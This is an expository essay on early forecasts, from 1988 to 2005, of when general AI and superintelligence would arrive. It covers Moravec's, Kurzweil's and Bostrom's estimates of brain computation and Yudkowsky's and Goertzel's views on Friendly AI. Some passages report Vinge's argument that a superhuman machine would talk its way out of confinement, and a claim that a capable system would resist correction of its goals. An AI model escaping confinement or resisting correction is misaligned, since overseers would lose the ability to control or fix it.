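# Early forecasts of when general AI would make friendliness a practical concern

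## What the forecasters were trying to date

Around the year 2000, a small group of researchers and writers argued that machines with general intelligence might arrive within decades, perhaps within years, and that somebody had to work out beforehand how to make them friendly to people. Ben Goertzel (2002), an AI researcher who was then building a system called Novamente, wrote in May of that year that the morality of the AI programs in practical use was "not a serious issue". He reasoned that those programs were intelligent only in narrow domains, were operated by people, and affected the world only through human actions. If one of them served an immoral purpose, a human was to blame for setting it up that way. Goertzel expected this to change before very long, once machines had general intelligence.

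Most of the early dates come from five other people. Hans Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Vernor Vinge taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who had begun writing books about the future of computing, and Nick Bostrom was a philosopher who studied risks to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

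### When friendliness becomes practical

In Goertzel's remark, the moral question depends on generality and autonomy, two properties that the programs of 2002 lacked. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, whereas a chess program handles one. Goertzel added that an AGI need not imitate the human mind and would probably surpass it. Autonomy means acting on the world without a human operating the system or carrying out each action.

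Friendliness becomes a practical concern only when a machine is both general and autonomous, because then no human stands between its goals and their effects. A thermostat, the stock example of goal-directed behaviour in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), has some autonomy. It starts the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72 without anyone touching it, but it doesn't need to be taught ethics. In Goertzel's view, a very general machine that only answered typed questions would leave the responsibility with whoever acted on the answers. That is open to doubt, since a person who can't judge an answer has little control.

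Yudkowsky's threshold was slightly different. He was concerned with any AI that had "advanced to the point of making real-world plans in pursuit of goals". A system could do that while being much less capable than people in most respects, so his threshold may come before AGI. He and Goertzel agreed about the present, though. In a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the Singularity Institute conceded that all existing AIs were tools and made no independent decisions that could harm or benefit anybody.

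Self-modification adds urgency. A seed AI is designed to become more intelligent by improving its own code, and each more intelligent version should be better at making further improvements. This loop might produce a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence. Goertzel thought the growth would in theory be exponential, but admitted that nobody could estimate the exponent and that the process might run into unforeseen limits. Believers' estimates of how long the rise would take ranged from minutes to years. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" only for the fast end of that range, a matter of hours or days.

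The speed matters because engineers normally learn from failures. If the first self-improving system passes human intelligence within a week, there may be no second attempt. Yudkowsky therefore planned for a first version that must contain no unrecoverable errors, rather than assuming that someone could always shut it down. Goertzel was less sure that a hard takeoff would happen, but he thought its "mere plausibility" made the moral question more pressing.

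### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's remedy was Friendly AI, the work of producing friendliness in systems that make real-world plans, however far they surpass the human level. By friendliness he meant, roughly, behaviour that a person would recognise as benevolent. He thought a machine has no nature until somebody builds one, so he rejected the idea, common in films and robot stories, that safety is a set of laws holding a machine's true nature in check. He proposed to make benevolence the top goal, from which every other goal would follow. Such a system would protect itself only because it expected to do more good by surviving. Programmers would teach it what counts as friendly, and it would treat their statements as evidence about the right goal, so that it could accept a correction later. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote. The system would be able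 to rewrite its own goals but would not want to make them worse, just as Gandhi was free to become evil but did not want to.

### Five events, five dates

The forecasts attach dates to at least five different events, and much of the confusion about who predicted what comes from running them together.

Hardware parity is the date when a computer performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform. The date depends on that estimate and on which computer one has in mind, although it sounds like the firmest of the five. Yudkowsky took about 10^17 operations per second as an upper bound for the brain, based on some 10^14 synapses working at about 200 cycles a second (2 × 10^16, which he rounded up). By his figures, a single chip in March 2001 performed about 10^9 operations per second, and chip speeds doubled every couple of years. IBM had announced a machine for 2005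 that would perform 10^15. A single chip would need twenty doublings to match the IBM machine, which would take until about 2041 at two years per doubling. So two people who agree about the brain and the pace of progress can still name parity dates some 36 years apart if one is thinking of a supercomputer and the other of a single chip.

Human-level AI is a system that does what people can do across the range of intellectual tasks. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that did most to spread the idea of the Singularity, forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence and based its estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Such an estimate also needs an assumption about software, because fast hardware does not supply the program. Yudkowsky described the usual picture as a rising curve of computing power, with AI appearing when the curve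 crosses a flat line that marks the power of one brain. He preferred to imagine a falling line for the cleverness a researcher needs to build an AI, which drops as computers get faster until it reaches the level of the best project of the day. On his picture, a brilliant team could succeed well before hardware matches the brain, and a field of mediocre teams could succeed well after. He wrote that nobody knows how much computing power an AI takes.

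The third event is the first working seed AI, and authors differ on whether it comes before or after human-level AI. Goertzel used the term for a system that was already generally intelligent and had begun rewriting itself. Yudkowsky defined it by its purpose, with no minimum level of intelligence, and thought it prudent to assume that a self-modifying system could start increasing its intelligence before it had general intelligence. On that view, human-level AI might be a brief stage in a seed AI's development.

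Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Yudkowsky relayed a suggested scale on which a mind with three or four times human capacity counts as "transhuman" and one with a hundred or a thousand times as superintelligent. Arguments about hard takeoff are about how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. Vinge had little doubt that, if human-equivalent machines were possible, more intelligent ones could follow "shortly thereafter".

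The last event is the Singularity, which generally means the point after which change driven by greater-than-human intelligence is too fast or too strange to foresee. Writers defined it differently. Vinge meant a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. For Yudkowsky, it started the moment such intelligence existed, and would count as having happened even if progress mysteriously stopped there and superintelligence never came. Goertzel defined it as technological change so fast that an individual human mind can no longer follow it even in outline. His definition does not mention AGIs, though he expected them to make most of the discoveries. He got his date by extending curves of progress in various technologies.

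An invented forecaster shows how far apart the dates can lie. Writing in 2000, she expects:

- hardware parity in 2015, in the largest supercomputer
- human-level AI in 2030, because the software needs another fifteen years
- a seed AI in 2034, once such systems are good enough at programming to redesign themselves
- superintelligence in 2036, after two years of self-improvement
- the Singularity in 2045, in Goertzel's sense, because factories and institutions take time to absorb what the new minds invent

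The items in that list do not contradict one another. If a journalist reports in 2016 that she wrongly promised thinking machines by 2015, the journalist is mistaken, since her only forecast due by then concerned processor speed. If she adopts Yudkowsky's usage, her date for the Singularity becomes about ten years earlier, when the first machine passes the human level, but she still expects the same events.

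### Why concern comes before arrival

Friendliness becomes a practical concern before any of the five dates, because preparation takes time. Let A be the year of the first system that is general and autonomous enough to matter (or of the first seed AI, for anyone who expects a takeoff to begin there), and let P be the number of years needed to learn how to make it friendly and to get its builders to use what was learned. Work has to start by A − P.

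Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and thinks preparation will take ten years. Her starting year is 2030 − 10 = 2020, so in 2001 she can reasonably work on something else. Another person expects AGI only in 2050 but thinks the problem is deep and will take fifty years. His starting year is 2050 − 50 = 2000, so in 2001 he is already late, and the problem is more urgent for him even though his forecast is more distant. To answer the argument, a critic who shows that AGI is further off than the enthusiasts say therefore also needs a view about the preparation time, P.

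Nobody knows A, so a forecaster must also choose which estimate of it to use. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious structural design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. The Singularity Institute applied the same reasoning to dates in *What is Friendly AI?*. It considered thirty years to AI a cautious guess for a futurist, and five years until somebody needed Friendly AI a cautious guess for a person responsible for safety. The two figures are compatible because the five years was a planning assumption, not a prediction that AI would probably arrive by 2006. Suppose the forecaster in the first example above, whose best guess is 2030, also sees some real chance of arrival by 2015. Planning for that chance moves her starting year from 2020 to 2005.

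The higher the stakes, the smaller the chance that deserves planning. Yudkowsky compared an AI powerful enough to affect billions of lives with a traffic-control AI responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians. He argued that, on a strict count, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should matter as much as the certainty of the traffic system. The arithmetic roughly works, since 0.1% of six billion is six million. He did not claim to live by such arithmetic, and its obvious weakness is that it can justify worrying about almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough. It supports preparing for early dates only if their probability is more than negligible.

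The Institute did not think the preparation would be a large job. Yudkowsky expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. Taken alone, that suggests a short P and a relaxed schedule. Part of the case for starting at once was that design decisions become difficult to change. *What is Friendly AI?* compares this to the Y2K bug. Storing years as four digits takes almost no effort if the programmer thinks of it at the outset, but a great deal if thousands of programs already store two. A goal system that treats its first instructions as beyond correction might be similarly hard to replace, especially since a capable system would resist the replacement.

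Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, since brute force can substitute for insight. But Yudkowsky saw no obvious way for them to make it easier to build a friendly one, which he considered a problem of understanding. If he was right, waiting brings AI closer without shortening the time needed to learn how to make it friendly. He thought that with enough spare computing power, any good hacker might manage to build an AI, even without ever having thought about friendliness.

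Goertzel's view complicates the subtraction. He agreed that the question was important but disagreed with nearly everything in Yudkowsky's method, and he thought neither of them could settle it by reasoning alone. He expected researchers to get a much better practical sense of it once they had "subhuman but still moderately intelligent AGI's to experiment with"; until then, definitive claims about the right route would be out of place. On this view, P includes work that can begin at any time and work that has to wait for prototypes. If the experiments take longer than the interval between the first useful prototype and the first dangerous machine, starting the other work early can't make up the difference. A hard takeoff could shrink that interval to days.

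## Forecasts from computer speed: Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, 1988 to 2005

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil based their dates largely on the speed of computers. In this method, a forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, extends the trend in computer speed to the year when a computer of some chosen price will match it, and assumes that suitable software will exist by then or soon after. Bostrom described the hardware part of the calculation similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*.

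If a computer at the chosen price performs C operations per second today, the brain performs B, and speed per dollar doubles every D years, then hardware parity is D × log2(B/C) years away. This formula does not account for software. Because it uses a logarithm, a tenfold error in B shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years if speed doubles annually and under seven if it doubles every two years. An error in D usually matters more, because it stretches or shrinks the whole interval.

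### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated B from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because biologists understood its job unusually well, and because robot builders had already written programs that did something similar. He counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The calculation runs as follows:

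1. The retina sends the brain about a million reports of edges and movement, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, and renews them about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report from a comparable video image.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

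This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the overall effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. His figure therefore assumes that somebody will discover what those groups do and write compact code for it. If engineers instead have to copy the brain neuron by neuron, they would need more powerful hardware.

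*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) collects critics' objections and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised structure, could stand for the dense three-dimensional cortex. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this was a slip, because a smaller ratio gives a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. In a separate calculation, Sandberg assumed 10^8 columns of cortical cells with 10^14 links between them, each carrying about 100 pulses a second, and one instruction per pulse. That gives 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

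Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide to useful computation. He admitted that the retina might be more or less tightly engineered than the rest of the brain, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing one. The dispute affects the date less than its size suggests, because a hundredfold increase in B adds only 6.6 doublings, or seven to thirteen years.

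Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer of roughly 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he took the closeness of the match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

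The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and the 1/30 comes from dividing one of the numbers in question by the other. Moravec put a person's ability at plain calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which on his own estimate of the brain's power is an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14. A brain's efficiency at a task it did not evolve for can evidently be almost anything. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than he thought, Kasparov's efficiency would be 1/3,000, which would also have sounded plausible.

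### From the estimate to a date

The paper's dates depend on the price of computers. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not think anybody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people cost so much less. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

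The last computer in Moravec's price table, a 1997 Gateway desktop, delivered 350 MIPS for $2,950, or about 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 takes 19.7 more doublings. Moravec estimated that computer performance had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would reach parity in about 2036, 2027 and 2017 respectively. Moravec forecast parity in the 2020s, and in home computers before 2030, so his forecast would hold even if progress slowed somewhat from the fastest of these rates.

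Moravec's forecast fails if progress in computer hardware stops. In 1996, articles in scientific magazines and newspapers warned that this might happen within a decade, as the features on chips shrank towards 0.1 micrometres. Moravec answered that experienced engineers had written similar articles in the mid-1970s, when features were about 3 micrometres across, and that the industry had then solved every problem they listed and sped up. He expected existing techniques to last another decade and new kinds of component to take over afterwards. One false alarm is weak evidence against the later warnings, though the competitive pressure he described was real.

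Moravec had been producing dates of this kind for more than twenty years, and he reviewed them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004). In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and estimated about 10^12 per second, a million times what his laboratory's computers could do. He calculated in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years. In the introduction to his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he therefore offered the prospect of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". No such project took place. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people matched the weapons laboratories' effort.

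Moravec first used the retina in his calculation in *Mind Children* (1988). He scaled up by number of neurons and estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. If the trend in the price of computing continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this figure before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In the publisher's description of the book, machines reach human equivalence "within forty years", or by about 2028. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead of neurons, which made his estimate for the brain ten times larger. But the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed, so he still expected the $1,000 machine in about 2030.

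That date stayed stable because the two unrelated revisions happened to cancel, though one can also take its stability as a sign that the method is robust.

Moravec's date for the supercomputer came first. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The hardware Moravec had described in 1988 therefore existed six years early and at a lower price than he had specified, but humanlike intelligence did not follow. Moravec could fairly say that nobody had given the machine to roboticists, and that his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold in the meantime. The vehicles his company was building that year ran on computers that performed about a billion operations per second, which he rated at the level of a guppy.

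Around 1998 Moravec was also giving different dates for different events. He expected home computers with the power of a brain before 2030. In the 1998 paper he compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, and thought it would take another half century to cover the highest peaks (movement, hand-eye coordination, dealing with other people). A heading in his magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, written when Apple's first iBook laptop was new, gives 2050 as the date when robot brains start to rival human intelligence, on computers of the same 100 trillion instructions per second. Both dates fall around the middle of the century, about twenty years after the cheap hardware. Moravec also told a commentator who wanted a crash programme that he was content with "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", but this was a passing remark in a reply and deserves less weight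 than the considered dates.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

The best reason to doubt such forecasts in 1998 was that, after half a century of work, computers had barely matched insects on Moravec's own scale. Many experienced AI researchers thought a few centuries was a more believable forecast.

Moravec argued that AI research had been short of computing power for most of its existence. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of the argument for his book *Robot*, explains that shrinking budgets cancelled out the gains in computing power per dollar. In the mid-1960s, defence money gave AI laboratories the use of $10 million machines. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations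 by the end of that decade. The price table supports this account, listing a 1968 PDP-10 at about 0.7 MIPS for $500,000 and a 1986 Sun-3 workstation at 2 MIPS for $10,000.

Researchers could not keep buying cheaper machines forever. Around 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and after that the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec pointed out that programs then began to read ordinary print and handwriting and to transcribe continuous speech, and that robots drove long distances on roads. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. Progress in computer chess, which computer manufacturers had sponsored throughout, had never stalled.

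If he was right, thirty years of disappointing results are not evidence that intelligence is especially hard to program, because hardly anybody had tried with adequate machines. He expected software to keep up after 1990 because more power would let researchers test ideas that had been hopeless before.

Hanson, an economist, found two gaps in Moravec's argument. He first asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it is the typical researcher's, one could speed up progress enormously by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that nobody had a good one, but some AI laboratories had owned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

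In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. This experience supports his claim that the official power of special hardware exaggerated what researchers could use, though it covers only one machine.

Hanson's other objection was that the trend came from a selected group of fields. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had followed processor speed, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they could see that speed was the obstacle. They had chosen problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much a program knew, and the trend need not carry over to those problems. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface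 of thought, and that the intuition underneath needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he then granted that faster machines might not deliver the knowledge. Without answering yes or no, Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and repeated that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the rate of progress.

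### Vinge's window

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. He was more careful in the main text. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He already had an example of a forecast that might prove too optimistic. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good had thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and only seven years of that century remained when Vinge wrote.

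Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in several ways, of which artificial intelligence was only one. A large computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge saw this variety as a reason for confidence, since any one route would be enough. His window of 2005 to 2030 therefore covered more possibilities than Moravec's dates and was not a forecast of AI specifically.

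On the AI route, he thought it probably foolish to hope for human-equivalent software before computer hardware matched the brain. He expected the programming to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and therefore expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

The length of the wait depended on the size of the gap between computers and the brain, and estimates of that gap varied widely. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, the maker of the Connection Machine. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally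 believed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of 10^10. By the formula above, closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings and closing a gap of 10^10 takes 33. At two years per doubling, the first minority's estimate implies parity in the largest machines around 2012, and the second's implies parity around 2058.

If hardware parity arrives between 2002 and 2032, and the software some time after that, then the AI route alone should give a window that opens and closes later than Vinge's 2005 to 2030. Vinge could give earlier dates because he also considered other routes. He judged that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building an artificial mind, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, and he thought the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else.

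Vinge described what would happen if his forecast failed, which is rare in this literature. If the larger estimates of the brain's computing power were right, or if machines could not think, as some philosophers argued, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress needed. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

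Vinge was the most pessimistic of the three about control. He argued that a superhuman machine could not be confined, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually talk his way out. He also thought built-in rules were unreliable, because any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one. That left only the chance to set the initial conditions well, and anyone who accepted his argument would have to do so before the date forecast for superhuman intelligence.

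### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Moravec and Vinge extrapolated a trend in hardware, and Kurzweil added a theory of why it should continue, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he argued that biological and technological evolution both speed up because they use the products of each stage to build the next. Engineers, for example, design new computers on the previous generation. On this view, Moore's law in chips was only the latest episode of a longer trend that had run through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, so another technology would take over when chips reached their limits.

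He put the idea into equations in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

- V = c1 × W
- dW/dt = c2 × V

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so W and V both grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. In Kurzweil's historical data, however, the doubling time shrank from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year in the 1990s. He therefore added N, the money spent on computing, which he assumed also grows exponentially, and changed the second assumption to dW/dt = c2 × N × V. The growth rate of knowledge is then c1 × c2 × N, which keeps rising, so the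 growth is double exponential.

Kurzweil fitted a curve to the data in which $1,000 buys 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00) calculations per second. For 2000, this gives about 2.5 × 10^9, with a doubling time of about 14 months. The curve reaches his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16, around 2023. He got the brain estimate by multiplying connections by speed, as Yudkowsky did.

The exponential growth in Kurzweil's equations follows mostly from his assumption that doubling knowledge always doubles computer speed, with no diminishing returns. If speed grew only with the square root of knowledge, because the easy improvements come first, the simple version of the model would have speed rising in a straight line instead. A century of past data fits Kurzweil's version better, but the model cannot show that returns will stay constant, which is what a sceptic would want to know.

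In the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's raw computing ability by about 2019, and something like human-level AI to follow about ten years later. He described computers in 2029 that routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People would still be arguing about whether machine intelligence equalled human intelligence in all its variety.

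*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) more or less kept both dates, with a $1,000 computer matching the brain in about 2020 and a machine passing the Turing test in 2029. Kurzweil had by then made a public bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He now gave a range for the brain, from Moravec's 10^14 up to 10^16 operations per second, and used the upper end as his working figure. He reserved 10^19 for copying a particular person's brain in detail.

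Kurzweil's 2005 book gave a date for the Singularity, 2045, which his 1999 book had not. He used the word for a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, which he expected people to share in by merging with their machines. He derived the year from another hardware calculation. He projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations per second and that the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That spending would buy 10^9 units of $1,000 each, adding 10^35 operations per second of capacity every year. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 operations per second each come to 10^26. The machines built in a single year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together, and he thought a ratio of that size justified calling the change a Singularity. He explicitly declined to place it in the early 2030s, when by his figures the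 machines built in a year would only match the capacity of all human brains.

The arithmetic is correct, but it equates intelligence with the number of operations a computer can perform. A warehouse full of processors would pass the same test even with no useful software to run.

### Hardware without a program

Forecasters can use parity to estimate when a computer could run a mind, but not when someone will have written the program, so human-level AI may come well before parity or well after it. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec wrote his thesis, thought the computers of the 1970s lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. He used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, human-level AI could have come decades before parity, and forecasters could not have predicted it from processor speeds.

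Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made the usual objection in his comment on the 1998 paper. He wrote that an intelligent machine needs the proper structure as well as speed. He recalled that the organisers of Japan's "fifth generation" project had advertised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform, and that not much had come of the project. He doubted that a faster processor would solve the old problems of AI, such as how to represent complex knowledge or give a program common sense.

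Moravec's replies over the years varied in quality. He told Duch that scale matters more than most of the field believed. A mouse's brain is a thousandth the size of a human's, he argued, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, yet AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionfold shortfall in computing power. This supports the claim that hardware is necessary, which Duch had already granted.

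Another of his replies appealed to evolution. Natural selection produced intelligence by small steps, each useful in itself, in what he put at no more than 10^18 survival experiments. Engineers could follow the same path and occasionally look up the answer in biology. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, had turned this into a timetable:

| Period | What the robots of that generation can do |
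|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow fixed programs around a house or factory, with roughly a reptile's brain power |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure, like a small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of their surroundings, perhaps as well as a monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about that simulation, with most human abilities |

So Moravec did have a plan for developing the software. By 1998 he expected robots to reach a lizard's level of competence by 2010, at the end of the first period. The weakness of the forecast is its pace. Evolution shows that a path exists, but engineers would have to cover four hundred million years of it in four decades, ten million times faster than evolution did. Moravec supported that ratio by pointing out that the information-handling capacity of computers had grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems. He was again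 using a fact about hardware to predict how fast software would develop.

His most interesting reply concerned learning. At 1 MIPS, he observed in the 1998 paper, the best vision programs were small and finely hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, programs weighed so many possibilities, with so many adjustable parameters, that a learning procedure tuned them better than an overworked programmer could. Programs for reading printed text had already made this change as computers got faster. He expected manufacturers to process large sets of training examples on machines perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer, and then copy the result into every robot they sold. This explains how faster hardware produces better software, because the computer takes over part of the discovery. But it does not support Moravec's parity date, because that date is for a $1,000 computer that would only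 run the trained program, and progress on this account depends on the computer that does the training.

Moravec also used a small model to try to make his intuition precise for Hanson. In it, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the cost of computing halves each year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS, so 1,000 researchers with a workstation each must wait until year 20 for sufficient hardware. If half of them are dismissed and the savings are spent on computers for the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. If only ten remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14, provided they can make all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec doubted that they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and lucky discoveries require many people trying.

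Hanson answered that the model was missing its main part, an account of how many trials success requires and how the number of trials depends on people and machines. Without one, and if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best policy would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap. Nobody thinks that is sensible, because people learn things in the meantime. The forecast should therefore include the rate at which they learn, and Moravec had no estimate of it.

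Kurzweil replied in 2005 that researchers could copy the program from the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was also improving exponentially, and scientists had already modelled several regions in some detail, so he expected usable models of the whole brain by the late 2020s. He added that the brain's design could not be hopelessly complicated, since the genome that specifies it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Moravec had similarly observed that the human genome holds only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. But a short specification can still be very hard to understand, and the genome describes a newborn's brain, which needs years of experience before it can do most of what people mean by intelligence. Kurzweil's answer does address software, but it makes his forecast depend on extrapolating progress in brain scanning as well as computer speed.

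Vinge, who claimed least about the software, probably had the soundest position. He simply expected it to be late.

### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought these forecasts to a much larger public, although he disliked them. In 1998 he met Kurzweil at a conference and received an advance copy of part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Until then he had assumed that thinking machines were far off, partly because he expected chips to stop improving by about 2010. Advances in molecular electronics changed his mind. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he wrote that by 2030 industry would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by the same year.

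Joy's date was thus also based on hardware, and he largely trusted Kurzweil and Moravec that the software would follow. He added a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited damage. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work and accept limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, not that they make the machines friendly.

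## Bostrom's case for superintelligence by 2033

More than two years before Joy's article appeared, Bostrom made similar hardware calculations and also argued where the software would come from. Bostrom (1997) dated the first version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* 10 December 1997, when he was at the London School of Economics. A futures-studies journal published the paper in 1998. He revised the text that October and added four postscripts between then and 2008, checking whether his predicted dates still held.

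Bostrom made the case that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Moravec had predicted cheap hardware in the 2020s, and Kurzweil a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029. Bostrom's argument needs more steps than theirs because it concerns superintelligence, which on his account comes after human-level AI.

### Two estimates of the brain

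For an upper bound, Bostrom took 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each, let every synapse carry about 100 signals a second, and allowed 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × 5 × 10^3 × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this down to 10^17 operations per second. Yudkowsky got the same figure by rounding 2 × 10^16 up, so their estimates agree less closely than the rounded figures suggest.

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer need not copy that redundancy. His lower bound was the 10^14 that Moravec had derived from the retina. If the retina was unrepresentative, Bostrom expected the cortex to be the more wasteful of the two, because evolution has presumably optimised low-level jobs such as detecting edges more than higher thought.

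The bounds differ by a factor of 1,000 because they assume different levels of engineering knowledge. The upper bound, 10^17 operations per second, is enough to simulate every neuron individually in simplified form, while the lower bound of 10^14 is enough only if engineers have the compact programs that Moravec assumed. Bostrom pointed out that if researchers can discover such programs only by studying a complete working simulation, the first human-level AI will need hardware closer to the upper bound, because the programs won't be available until after it exists.

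To estimate dates, Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. The table repeats the calculation, with an extra row for the upper bound before rounding.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Dates Bostrom printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
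| 10^14 | 6.06 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
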